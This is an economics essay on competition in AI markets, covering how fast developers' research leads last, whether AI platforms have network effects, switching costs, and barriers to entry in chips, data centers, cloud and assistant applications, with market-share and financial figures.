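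Scarce computing power can itself protect a leader. Tadepalli uses a formula in which the speed of progress depends on research labor, whether human or AI, and on computing for experiments:

Speed ∝ labor^0.55 × computing^0.45

If AI doubles a leader's research labor and nothing else changes, its progress speeds up by only about 46%. A rival without the tools could keep pace by using 2.3 times as much computing. A rival with the same tools and staff but a quarter of the computing moves at 54% of the leader's speed, and it can make up the difference with software only if its software is better than the leader's. These figures depend on assumed exponents for research labor and computing, though Tadepalli argues that his conclusion doesn't.

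So far, the AI developer with the most computing power has not always had the highest sales. Anthropic almost certainly had much less computing power than OpenAI in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. Yet its annualized revenue had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026, when OpenAI's was around $40 billion. Higher revenue does not necessarily mean better models.

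A lasting lead is also less likely if several leading developers automate their research at about the same time. If OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, keep up with each other's tools, both move faster and neither gains much on the other. A newcomer is in a weaker position because it pays list price for the public models, has fewer chips for experiments and has no private tools.

A short delay matters more if each generation of AI speeds up development of the next. Suppose the leader's pace of progress doubles every six months and its rival gets each set of tools six months late. After a year and a half, the leader has made seven years' worth of progress at the old pace and the rival three and a half, although the rival is only about five months behind. METR found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating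 Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a simple extrapolation leads to AI that fully improves itself in less than a year. Extrapolating from one doubling is risky, and a shortage of computing could slow the process. If such a gap opened, the leader could charge a great deal for work that only the newest model can do, while people who need help with an email could use a rival's model for almost nothing.

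## Do AI platforms have network effects?

An AI developer that leads because of faster research loses its lead if that research slows. A network effect would protect the developer better, because customers would stay with the most popular AI platform even after a rival had built a better model. AI platforms gain from use in several ways, but only some of these are network effects.

### Four advantages that grow with use

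| Advantage | What makes it grow | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from conversations and agent sessions | Everyone's past use | Data feedback loop |
| Tools and connectors that work with one model | The number of users their makers can reach | Indirect network effect |
| A workspace that colleagues share | The number of colleagues on the same service | Direct network effect within one organization |
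| An assistant's memory | One person's own past use | Switching cost |

Developers can learn from records of users correcting an answer or giving up on it. Sessions with agents, which carry out long tasks such as repairing a program, are especially informative because the repaired program either works or fails. Each user benefits from other people's past use even if those people leave, so this is a data feedback loop.

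Schrepel and Pentland (2023), in *Competition Between AI Foundation Models*, expect the tenth million users to improve a general-purpose model less than the first million did. The app-tracking firm Sensor Tower estimates that ChatGPT has over 1.1 billion monthly users, Gemini 662 million and Claude 245 million (The American Bazaar, 2026). If each doubling of users made an assistant worth $1 a month more to everyone, ChatGPT's data would be worth about 73 cents a month more than Gemini's, $2.20 more than Claude's and $10 more than that of a start-up with a million users. As in search, the feedback loop would hold back a start-up much more than a large rival.

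Connectors let a model use another program, such as a company's calendar or accounts. If each connector works with only one model, a popular model attracts connectors as a popular console attracts games. Suppose a connector costs $20,000 to write and earns its maker $1 per user. It is worth writing for a model with 100,000 interested users but not for one with 5,000. If the same connector works with both models, the smaller model's 5,000 users get it too, and the larger model loses this advantage. In 2024 Anthropic published a common format for connectors, the Model Context Protocol, which OpenAI and Google later adopted.

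Colleagues who share an assistant's files and past conversations benefit from using the same service. Suppose each gains 10 cents a month from every colleague on it. In a company of 201 people, that comes to $20 a month each, so nobody would move alone to a product that was only $5 a month better. But the company usually chooses for everyone, and if all 201 move together, they lose only the time it takes to transfer their files. Because the effect stays within each company, a newcomer can win one company at a time. The effect would reach further if companies shared workspaces with their clients and suppliers.

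An assistant that remembers a user's allergies and how they like their letters written takes effort to replace. If teaching a rival the same things would take five hours and the user values an hour at $20, the rival has to be worth $100 more to the user to justify switching. The user could avoid most of that work by asking the old assistant to list what it remembers and giving the list to the new one. Schrepel and Pentland expect strong competition in personal assistants because other people's data does little to adapt an assistant to its owner. However, memory can create a network effect when it is combined with learning from everyone's conversations, as Hagiu and Wright argued for search.

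### The arguments for and against tipping

Schrepel and Pentland argued in 2023 that AI developers compete more to win the whole market than for shares of it. A popular model gives its developer more data to learn from, more money to license data from sites such as Reddit, a reputation that attracts partners, and more money for advertising. They expected a handful of firms to dominate general-purpose models, with chance and early leads helping to decide which. They expected more firms to survive in models for particular industries, because these models serve different needs. A model that helps judges write rulings, for example, would not suit a sporting goods company.

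Only the extra data creates a feedback loop like the one in search. Being able to pay for licenses and advertising is an economy of scale, and an investor can give that money to a rival with few users. Schrepel and Pentland also accept that smaller firms may reach similar quality as the returns to data fall, in which case a dominant firm need not have the best model.

*Contested Ground* (2025), a Charles River Associates paper, supports the case for tipping by analogy. It lists network effects and data feedback loops among the forces that can tip a market, and notes that the loops can protect a leader even against a better product. The OECD's June 2026 policy brief, *Artificial Intelligence markets*, warns that feedback loops and customer lock-in could add to the advantage of moving first, citing Hagiu and Wright (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Competition Policy*, among others.

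Others think regulators are applying the lessons of search and social media to a different kind of market. The Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* calls such concerns about generative AI "unjustified and overstated". The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE) told the U.S. Justice Department that it doubts data network effects shield established AI firms from competition.

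If AI platforms had strong network effects, newcomers would struggle however good their models were, and the early leader would keep its customers even after losing its technical lead.

### Entry, turnover and prices

The OECD counted 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026, while the number of active models rose from 22 to 453. To see which developers lead, the OECD compares models by price and by their scores on standard tests, and calls the best quality available at each price the economic frontier. The number of developers with a model on the frontier has risen from two to eight in three years, and they typically stay there for only a few months.

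Newcomers can therefore build a leading model without a large base of existing users. But the frontier only describes which models are for sale, so a developer could fall off it and keep its customers. The OECD notes that data on market shares are hard to obtain.

The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. Falling prices don't rule out market power, because costs have fallen too. If a price drops from $10 to $2 while the cost of serving the customer drops from $5 to $0.30, the seller's margin rises from 50% to 85%. Customers may not be spending less, since agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots do.

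The OECD expects the risks to competition to grow. It lists data feedback loops as a feature of AI models, and network effects and switching costs as features of the applications built on them. It also warns that common standards, which make it easier to switch suppliers, can create their own network effects if a few companies bundle their products around them.

### What happens when a better model comes out?

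The best public evidence on purchases comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. They can switch models by changing only the model name in their code.

Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, used OpenRouter's records for January to April 2025 to follow the release of three models. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, extended the work to December and added records from Microsoft's Azure cloud. They compared use of each new model with use of the five most popular existing ones for about 20 days before and after its release.

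When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell almost as much as use of the new model rose, while OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini lost hardly any use. Use of Google's cheap, fast Gemini 2.0 Flash also grew quickly, but no rival lost noticeable use, so the model seems to have attracted new work. These comparisons have no control group, so other events in the same weeks could distort them.

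Customers evidently care about more than price and test scores. In spring 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained more popular on OpenRouter than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though it cost $3 per million tokens, compared with $1.25 for Gemini, and scored 60.4% on a coding test in its basic mode, compared with Gemini's 72.9%. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have been better in ways the test didn't measure, had a stronger brand, or fitted better into coding tools. Google also limited use of the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

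The company with the largest share of tokens on OpenRouter changed repeatedly in 2025. Anthropic's share peaked at 50% early in the year, Google's passed 40% by midyear, and xAI took the lead after releasing a cheap coding model in August. None of the ten most popular models in December had existed in February. A strong network effect would have made it much harder for xAI to catch up within weeks.

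Competition was weaker within particular uses. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a common measure of concentration, is the sum of the squares of firms' percentage shares and equals 10,000 for a monopoly. It was between 3,000 and 5,000 in programming, health and marketing, about the level for two or three equal firms, and close to 8,000 in translation. The leaders were mostly general-purpose models, with Google's ahead in just over half of the 12 uses, whereas Schrepel and Pentland had expected a leader in each specialty.

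In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) followed 358 model versions on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026. A leading version had lost half its share of revenue 12 weeks after its launch period, and about 96% after a year. Newer versions from other developers took about four-fifths of the lost share, or two-thirds under a different definition of a leading version.

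Zhang and colleagues' result seems to contradict the Claude case, in which users moved within one developer's family, but the two cover different periods. In the first weeks after a release, customers mostly upgrade to their supplier's new model, whereas over a year they also compare it with rivals' models. Share also lasts much longer in some uses than in others. A leading version lost half its share in nine weeks in programming and in seven months in role-play, but its share did not decline in translation, where an older model may be good enough.

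Zhang and colleagues estimate that the ability a developer carries into its next versions loses 40% to 50% of its value a year, while a single version loses 96%. A company that keeps releasing good models can therefore keep its market position, but its existing users give it little protection.

### How often do companies change suppliers?

OpenRouter's customers are unusually free to leave. Few are large companies with negotiated contracts, which Zhang and colleagues expect to switch more slowly. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that only 11% of corporate teams changed their model provider in the past year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from the same provider. That 11% is still more than ten times the rate at which British customers change cloud providers.

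Market shares have moved much faster than that. According to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise*, OpenAI's share of companies' spending on language models fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40%. These figures match estimates by Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, so they may overstate Anthropic's share. As in cloud computing, market growth can shift shares even when few customers leave. If total spending tripled and OpenAI kept all its existing revenue but won 16% of the new spending, its share would fall from 50% to about 27%.

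Companies that use several AI models may still rely on one supplier. In the Azure records, the share of companies using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% in mid-2025. Most of these companies still did more than 90% of their work with a single model, and Demirer and colleagues interpret this as a sign that they were experimenting with the others. Nearly all the popular models on Azure came from OpenAI at the time, so a company using two models often had one supplier. Two of the researchers worked at Microsoft and Fradkin worked at Amazon, and both companies sell access to AI models.

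Fradkin's evidence on suppliers is more direct. He found that four popular applications, two for coding and two for chatting with characters, each used models from several developers. An application that already works with several suppliers can easily move its business between them.

A large enough price difference can also move customers. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a study in which closed models, whose parameters the developer keeps private, handled about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens between May and September 2025. Closed models cost $1.86 per million tokens on average, compared with $0.23 for open ones. By July 2026 the closed models of the four leading American developers handled 23%. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its work from Claude to models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

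However, a developer's share of tokens can differ greatly from its share of spending. If prices had stayed at their 2025 levels and all the other tokens had gone to open models, the 23% would still have accounted for about 71% of spending. The American developers lost much of the cheap work but may have kept most of the valuable work.

### How experience can tie a business to one model

A company that builds a product on an AI model learns how to write instructions for it, which mistakes to check for and how to connect it to other software. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, show how this experience can keep the company, which they call the deployer, from leaving. Their model has four steps:

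1. A developer sets a fee for using its model and decides how much to publish about it, from manuals and tools to the parameters themselves.
2. The deployer adapts the model for its own customers. The more those customers use the product, the more the deployer learns about the model.
3. A rival developer arrives with a model that is equally capable and charges a low fee, which the first developer matches.
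4. The deployer chooses again. Its experience lowers the cost of adapting the first developer's model further, while the information that developer published lowers the cost of adapting the rival's.

The deployer stays if its experience saves at least as much as the published information does:

k × use in the first period ≥ openness

Here k measures how much the deployer learns from each unit of use, and openness measures how much the published information helps. In one of Xu and colleagues' numerical examples, the deployer earns $10 per unit of use, the high fee is $2, the low fee is 80 cents and k is 0.03. The developer has three strategies. In the table, 100 is the cost of adapting either model with no experience and no published information.

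| Strategy | First fee | Openness | Cost of adapting the same model again | Cost of adapting the rival's | Developer's revenue over both periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest: publish everything and let the deployer go | $2 | 0.55 | 73 | 65 | $24.80 |
| Defend: charge the high fee and publish less | $2 | 0.32 | 76 | 76 | $36.10 |
| Dominate: charge the low fee to encourage use | $0.80 | 0.38 | 72 | 72 | $25.90 |

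The developer chooses to defend, limiting what it publishes just enough to make staying as cheap for the deployer as leaving. If learning were weaker, keeping the deployer would not be worthwhile, and the developer would harvest. If learning were much stronger, the developer might charge the low fee, because the extra use would teach the deployer enough to make it stay.

The result changes if the deployer can apply its experience to another model. If all of it carried over in the "defend" case, the cost of adapting the rival's model would fall from 76 to about 58, and the deployer would leave. In practice, only some experience carries over. A company can run the same tests on any model, but knowing one model's typical mistakes may be little help with another's. A coding tool such as Cursor, which combines models from several developers, can also learn which suggestions programmers accept,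 regardless of which model produced them.

This lock-in is a switching cost rather than a network effect. Xu and colleagues also find that forcing a developer to publish everything can backfire. A developer that can no longer keep its customers has no reason to charge them a low fee at first, and the harm from the higher fee may outweigh the benefit of openness. This danger can disappear when experience is portable.

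Xu and colleagues' model is theoretical, and they have not measured k in any real market. It assumes that the rival's AI model is equally capable, whereas on OpenRouter a more capable AI model soon takes customers away. It also assumes that the deployer ignores the future when deciding how much to adapt, but a company that expected to switch would spend more on tests and tools that work with any AI model.

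The evidence is against a network effect strong enough to tip the market for business access to models. Customers add suppliers and try new models, and a developer with few users can win business customers quickly. An established supplier's main protection is each customer's switching cost, which is probably low for a simple application and higher for a large company with many systems built around one model.

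### Are consumer assistants stickier?

Estimates of ChatGPT's lead among consumers depend heavily on the measure used. Nolan (2026) reports Sensor Tower's figures, and Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) reports website data from the research firm Similarweb. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) covers both websites and apps. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) is a survey.

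| Measure | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of assistant users, May 2026 (Nolan) | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% |
| Share of visits to seven chatbot websites, October 2026 (Momentic) | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% |
| Share of website and app sessions at six chatbots, September 2026 (EconoTimes) | about 81% | under 10% | under 10% |
| U.S. adults who ever use it, February 2026 (Pew Research Center) | 44% | 24% | 6% |

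Session counts suggest that people open ChatGPT far more often than its rivals. It had 61 billion sessions in September, or about 56 for each of its 1.1 billion monthly users. The other five services together had about 15 billion. Even if all of those sessions belonged to Gemini and Claude, their users would average only 16 each. The comparison is rough, because the figures come from different firms and months and probably leave out Gemini's use inside other Google products.

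ChatGPT's share of website traffic still fell from about 86% in January 2025 to 64.5% a year later, while Gemini's rose from 5.7% to 21.5%, according to Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT traffic falls as Google’s Gemini gains ground, data shows* (2026). Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) puts ChatGPT's share at around 53% later in 2026, so October's 56.6% may be a partial recovery. Much of the lost share came from competitors' growth, since ChatGPT's sessions were roughly flat from July 2025 to June 2026 while Claude and Gemini gained.

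Most consumers seem to use one assistant at a time. *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), a July report from the app-tracking firm Apptopia, found that 86% of people use only one chatbot. Earlier in the year, Apptopia had found that one in five used several (Fortune, 2026), so using several may not be becoming more common. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found that only 17.6% of its survey respondents used a single service. But they were unusually interested in technology, and only 45 of them used Claude, so Apptopia's figure is a better guide to the general public.

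People may use only one assistant even when the others are easy to use. A second chatbot is often free and takes a minute to open, and it works just as well if none of your friends have it. ChatGPT's users may be staying with what they know, as many Google users do. Sensor Tower reports that people are increasingly willing to switch between assistants.

The evidence for consumer assistants doesn't fit a strong network effect either, since ChatGPT lost about 30 points of website share in under two years while it had by far the most users. Habit better explains its remaining lead, and the placement of assistants inside phones and office software also affects who gains. An assistant's memory of past conversations could make habits harder to break. The share of new claude.ai users still using it six months later rose from 25% to 45% (Rijo, 2026, *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid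 traffic, Similarweb finds*). Memory may have contributed to that rise, but so may better models, and more than half of the new users still left.

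## What still keeps new firms out of software, cloud and AI?

Users can easily try a new chatbot, but its developer first has to obtain computing power, which depends on several other markets. Chip designers sell to companies that run data centers. Cloud providers rent out the computing power, AI developers use it to train and run models, and software firms build applications on those models. Each layer has its own main barrier to entry, so one may be easy to enter while the next is almost closed to new firms.

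| Layer | Main barrier | Source of the barrier | A recent entrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Repeated design costs, and software written for Nvidia's chips | Scale, an indirect network effect and switching costs | Google's own AI chips succeeded, with Google as their first customer |
| Data centers and power | Raising billions of dollars and waiting for electricity | Scale in finance, and a scarce input | CoreWeave cut its 2025 spending plan by about 40% because of a late data center |
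| Cloud | A wide range of services, and customers who rarely leave | Scale and switching costs | CoreWeave got in by selling only AI computing |
| AI models | Paying for a new model every few months | Scale | xAI had a top-three model within 17 months of its founding |
| Applications | Reaching people inside the products they already use | Control of distribution, and sometimes network effects | ChatGPT won over a billion users, though its maker had no phone system, browser or office suite at its launch |

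### Why is Nvidia hard to challenge?

Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* (2025) puts Nvidia's share of GPUs for AI at more than 80%. In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion, twice as much as a year earlier. Its gross margin was 74.8%, which means that on average it charged about four times the direct cost of its products.

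A high gross margin is weak evidence of market power by itself, because it leaves out the fixed cost of designing chips. Nvidia's operating expenses, which include research, came to $9.2 billion in the quarter. A rival with a tenth of Nvidia's sales, the same gross margin and the same expenses would lose about $500 million a quarter. It would have to keep spending, because designers release new AI chips every year or two.

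A rival with a third of Nvidia's sales would make almost $20 billion a quarter. Even if competition cut prices by a third, it would still make about $7 billion. So the market is large enough for several designers that each spend as much on design as Nvidia does, and the cost of design can't explain why one firm has most of the market.

CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, helps keep new chipmakers out of AI. Programmers write AI tools for CUDA because most AI chips come from Nvidia, and companies buy Nvidia's chips partly because those tools run on them. This is an indirect network effect, like the one between a console and its games. Companies also have their own code that relies on CUDA, and adapting it to another chip is a switching cost.

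Suppose a rival's chips are as good as Nvidia's and 30% cheaper, and adapting a company's software to run on them costs $40 million in engineers' time. A company that spends $10 million a year on chips would save $3 million a year, so switching would take more than 13 years to pay off. A company that spends $10 billion a year would recover the cost in about five days. CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, therefore ties small customers to Nvidia much more tightly than large ones.

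Nvidia's largest customers have done the most to reduce their dependence on it. Google designs its own AI chips, tensor processing units (TPUs), and Epoch AI estimates that they gave it more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025. Google's own services provided demand for the chips from the start, and Google now also sells TPU systems to other companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta also design chips, and OpenAI has agreed to buy from AMD, Nvidia's closest rival in GPUs. Chip start-ups, which lack this in-house demand, had not won a significant market share by late 2025, according to the OECD.

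These efforts haven't yet reduced Nvidia's sales to its largest customers. Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of its data center products in the quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's securities filing. Sales to everyone else, including specialist AI clouds, industry and other businesses, grew by 195% to $47.5 billion. Given the growth in total data center sales, this implies that sales to hyperscalers grew by about 70%. Nvidia's sales are growing faster among customers who are less able to design their own chips.

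Politics has weakened Nvidia's position in the Chinese market for AI chips. Amid restrictions on the use of Nvidia's products there, Huawei had an estimated 28% of the market in 2025, against Nvidia's 54%. Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter includes no revenue from data center computing in China.

### Who makes the chips?

Nvidia designs chips but leaves the manufacturing to foundries, which make chips for other firms. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC holds about 90% of the contracts for the most advanced chips, and in 2024 its managers said that 99% of the world's AI accelerators (chips for AI work) used its technology. TSMC depends on the Dutch firm ASML, the only company that sells the extreme ultraviolet machines needed to print the finest circuits.

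Economies of scale keep new firms out of chip manufacturing. A modern plant costs so much that only a firm with very large orders can keep it busy enough to recover the investment. Samsung is the second-largest foundry. Intel, which had fallen behind, reportedly began large-scale production of the most advanced chips in the United States after investing $32 billion.

A new chip designer can use another company's factory, but only if that factory has capacity to spare. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, which would cover more than three years of its direct costs at the latest quarter's rate. Orders of that size can leave little capacity for a start-up. They are also a risk for Nvidia, which would have to honor them even if demand fell.

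### How much are the largest technology firms spending?

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on buildings, servers and other long-lived equipment in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That was 84% more than a year earlier. In all of 2024, the four firms spent about $250 billion.

| Company | 2026 spending planned in January | 2026 spending planned in October |
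|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | at least $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | at least $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

A newcomer doesn't have to match these totals, because a data center a hundredth of the size can run just as efficiently. The sums are a barrier mainly where customers want what only heavy spending can provide, such as capacity in every region or enough linked chips to train the largest models. Such spending fits Sutton's account of sunk costs whose size firms choose.

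A failing firm could recover some of the money. About 65% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure in the quarter went to servers and networking equipment, which such a firm could resell, though at a falling price. The rest went to data centers, which last seven to 40 years and are harder to put to another use.

The spending is straining even the leaders. The four firms' combined free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was $62 billion over the 12 months to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon's fell from a surplus of $14.8 billion to a deficit of $42.4 billion, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). Its cloud business, AWS, invested $51.1 billion in the third quarter, more than its sales of $46 billion. A firm can invest more than it sells for long only if it has another source of money, such as Google's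 search advertising or Amazon's shops, or investors willing to wait for returns.

Google had also promised to spend $924 billion on future purchases and $152 billion on leases and other obligations that had not yet begun. These agreements cover computing capacity, inventory and energy. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

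### Why does access to electricity matter so much?

Even a firm with enough money can't get a working data center immediately. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside companies delivered capacity late, although its finance chief said demand still exceeded supply. The investor newsletter Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*, calls power the bottleneck for the whole industry.

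Getting electricity soon is harder than paying for it. An AI chip might cost $40,000 with its share of the server, last five years and draw 1.5 kilowatts including cooling. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, it would use about $1,050 of electricity a year while losing $8,000 in value. Paying double for power would cost about $5,250 more over the chip's life, which is less than the value lost if it sat idle for one year. Builders will therefore pay well above the usual price for a site that already has power.

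A queue for a grid connection gives an advantage to whoever joined it first. This is not an economy of scale, since a large project may wait as long as a small one. If established firms connected their data centers while the grid still had spare capacity, newcomers now bear a cost that those firms never did, which is a barrier to entry even by Stigler's narrow definition. Large firms also have an advantage because they can start many projects at once, so a delay at one site affects a smaller share of their business.

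CoreWeave, a much smaller cloud provider, had fewer alternative sites. In November 2025, when an outside developer fell behind schedule on a data center, CoreWeave cut its planned spending for the year from $20–23 billion to $12–14 billion (Fortune, 2025). The affected customer agreed to a later delivery date, so CoreWeave kept the full value of the contract.

Shortages can also help newcomers. When the largest clouds have no capacity left, customers turn to anyone with chips and power.

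### How did specialist AI clouds get in?

CoreWeave began as a cryptocurrency mining business and now rents out computing power for AI, mostly on Nvidia's chips. It is the best known of the specialist AI clouds, or neoclouds, which also include Nebius, Crusoe and Lambda. Like the storage firm Wasabi, they sell one kind of service and avoid the cost of offering a full range.

CoreWeave's revenue grew by 168% to $3.66 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*). The company expected to invest $37–39 billion that year, almost three times its expected sales of $13.0–13.3 billion. At the end of September it had contracts for a further $132.5 billion of revenue, about ten times its expected 2026 sales, but it can collect most of that only after building the data centers.

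It has paid for this growth mainly by borrowing. Its debt rose from $35.6 billion in June to about $46.9 billion in September. Interest cost $846 million in the third quarter, four times its operating income of $207 million, and the company lost $709 million.

In October, investors lost confidence in CoreWeave. Bonds it had issued in June at 9.675% were yielding about 15%, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026), and its shares fell more than 40% in a month. Higher yields don't change what a company pays on bonds it has already sold, but they show the interest it would have to pay on new ones. The table gives the yearly payments on a loan for $1 billion of servers, paid off over five years.

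| Interest rate | Yearly payment | Extra cost compared with 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $231 million | none |
| 7.25% | $246 million | 6% |
| 10% | $264 million | 14% |
| 15% | $298 million | 29% |

A specialist that borrows at 15% would need to run its servers far more cheaply than a competitor that borrows at 5%. CoreWeave's finance chief said the parent company would not issue more unsecured debt at such yields through 2027. Unsecured debt is backed only by the company's general promise to pay. CoreWeave planned instead to borrow against particular customer contracts, at an expected 7% to 7.5%. Lenders accept the lower rate because they rely mostly on the customers' ability to pay.

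Customers have also become a direct source of funding. In the third quarter they advanced CoreWeave $2.1 billion, more than its operations generated in cash, and the company expected about $9 billion more over the following three months. *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* (Wheatley, 2026) reports the chief executive as saying that most of the capital for 2027 would come from customers' prepayments and hardware partners such as Nvidia.

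CoreWeave therefore depends on a few much larger companies. Microsoft, which competes with it in cloud computing, provided 62% of its revenue in 2024, according to the prospectus for CoreWeave's share sale. Nvidia sells CoreWeave chips, has invested in it and has promised to buy any capacity it can't sell through 2032, a deal worth billions of dollars. Nvidia has good reason to support CoreWeave, because Google and Amazon are designing chips to replace Nvidia's, and a cloud company without its own chips is a more dependable customer.

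CoreWeave's growth is good evidence that a new firm with less than a tenth of AWS's sales can run AI data centers well enough to win demanding customers, but much weaker evidence that it can do so independently. CoreWeave's operating margin was about 6%, while its interest expense was 23% of revenue. In this part of the cloud, size helps firms borrow cheaply and survive a bad year more than it helps them run computers cheaply.

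It is also unclear whether specialists are making ownership of computing power less concentrated. The five largest owners' share rose during 2024 and 2025, when CoreWeave was already growing fast. Nvidia's sales to other customers have since grown faster than its sales to hyperscalers, so the top five's share may have started to fall in 2026.

### What does a new model developer need?

A model developer can rent computing power instead of building data centers. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), leading developers used less than half of the world's AI computing power in the spring of 2026, when the total was equivalent to around 20 million Nvidia H100 chips. A newcomer with money could therefore bid for capacity, though OpenAI and Anthropic may increase their share quickly over the next few years.

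The harder part is paying for one model after another when each earns money for only a few months. Some developers cover this cost with income from another business. Meta told investors that its AI system Muse takes a lot of computing to run, and that it expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Until then, Meta can use its advertising revenue to cover the cost.

Some AI developers take money from a cloud provider. In November 2024 Amazon invested another $4 billion in Anthropic, which named AWS its main partner for training models. Such deals help a developer cover the cost of entry, but they also tie it to a company that may compete with it. Anthropic is only loosely tied to Amazon, since it also uses Google's and Microsoft's data centers.

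### Does it help to be built into a phone or an office suite?

Applications are the cheapest layer to enter, and the main difficulty there is reaching users. A company whose software is already on people's phones or in their offices can make its own assistant the default, or bundle it by including it in the price of something they already buy.

Defaults work through inattention, which is why many people in the search experiment stayed with Bing. An assistant that opens at the press of a phone button could benefit in the same way.

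Bundling can keep out a start-up even when its product is better. If an office suite includes an assistant worth $15 a month to each user at no extra charge, a start-up's assistant worth $20 adds only $5 of value. The start-up therefore can't charge the suite's users enough to cover the $6 a month its assistant costs to run.

1. If the suite's maker sells its assistant separately for $10, users gain $5 from it. They gain $8 from the start-up's at $12, so they choose the start-up.
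2. The maker then includes its assistant in the suite and raises the price of the whole suite by $5, with no option to refuse.
3. Every user now has an assistant. The start-up's product adds only $5 to what they already have, so they will pay at most $5 for it.
4. The start-up can't cover its $6 cost and leaves.

The start-up fails with a better product even if it has as many users as the suite's maker and the same costs, so its problem is neither scale nor a network effect. People who use the assistant do well at first, because they now gain $10 instead of $8, while people with no use for one pay $5 for nothing. Users are harmed later if the maker raises the price or stops improving the assistant once the start-up has left the market. This makes bundling hard to judge from prices alone.

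So far, controlling distribution has not determined which AI assistant leads. ChatGPT had far more monthly users than Gemini in 2026, although Google controls the Android phone system, the Chrome browser and the leading search engine. Gemini has been catching up, probably partly because of better models and partly because of its placement in Google's products, but usage totals don't show how much each contributed.

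Google's results suggest that strong distribution doesn't fully protect an older product. Search revenue grew by 12% in the third quarter of 2026, down from 19% in the first, while investors feared that AI would take some of its business. Quarterly revenue was still $63.4 billion, and some of the lost searches may go to Google's Gemini.

Suppliers can also buy distribution channels. Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, a website where developers share and download open models. Owning it could let Nvidia steer developers toward models and tools that work best on its chips. But anyone can copy the model files to another site, which limits how much Nvidia could influence developers.

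### Would cheap code open software markets to new firms?

AI coding agents can write, test and repair programs from a description. If they make software cheap to create, they weaken large software firms' oldest advantage, the ability to spread a program's cost over many users. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, expects AI to reduce costs and encourage new businesses, but warns that economies of scale, network effects and data could concentrate markets further.

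Suppose agents cut the cost of writing the program in the earlier example from $100 million to $10 million, while supplying each user still costs $0.10.

| Users | Average cost when the program costs $100 million | Average cost when it costs $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $100.10 | $10.10 |
| 10 million | $10.10 | $1.10 |
| 100 million | $1.10 | $0.20 |

A firm with 10 million users used to have a cost advantage of $90 per user over a firm with one million, and that advantage is now $9. At a price of $20, a newcomer breaks even with about 500,000 users instead of 5 million. In Sutton's basic model, a market that had room for four firms now has room for 12.

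The result changes if firms compete by adding features. A feature worth $1 to each user needs 30 million users to cover a cost of $30 million, but only 3 million users if the cost falls to $3 million. Every firm will therefore add more features, and users will come to expect them. If the leaders end up spending $100 million on a much better program, the newcomer has to spend about that much too. Users gain a great deal, but there is again room for only four firms.

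Established firms can use the same coding agents as new ones. Several developers sell coding models, and the leading model changes so often that no software company can keep the best one to itself. An incumbent also has an existing program for its agents to work on and years of customer reports about the program's faults. A new firm, however, doesn't have to preserve old features or protect the sales of an old product.

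Writing code is only part of what a software company pays for. If it makes up a fifth of total cost, and sales, support, security and administration make up the rest, then cutting the cost of coding by 90% lowers the total by 18%. AI may reduce the other costs too, but a product that calls an AI model every time someone uses it has a higher marginal cost than ordinary software, which makes the business harder for new and established firms alike.

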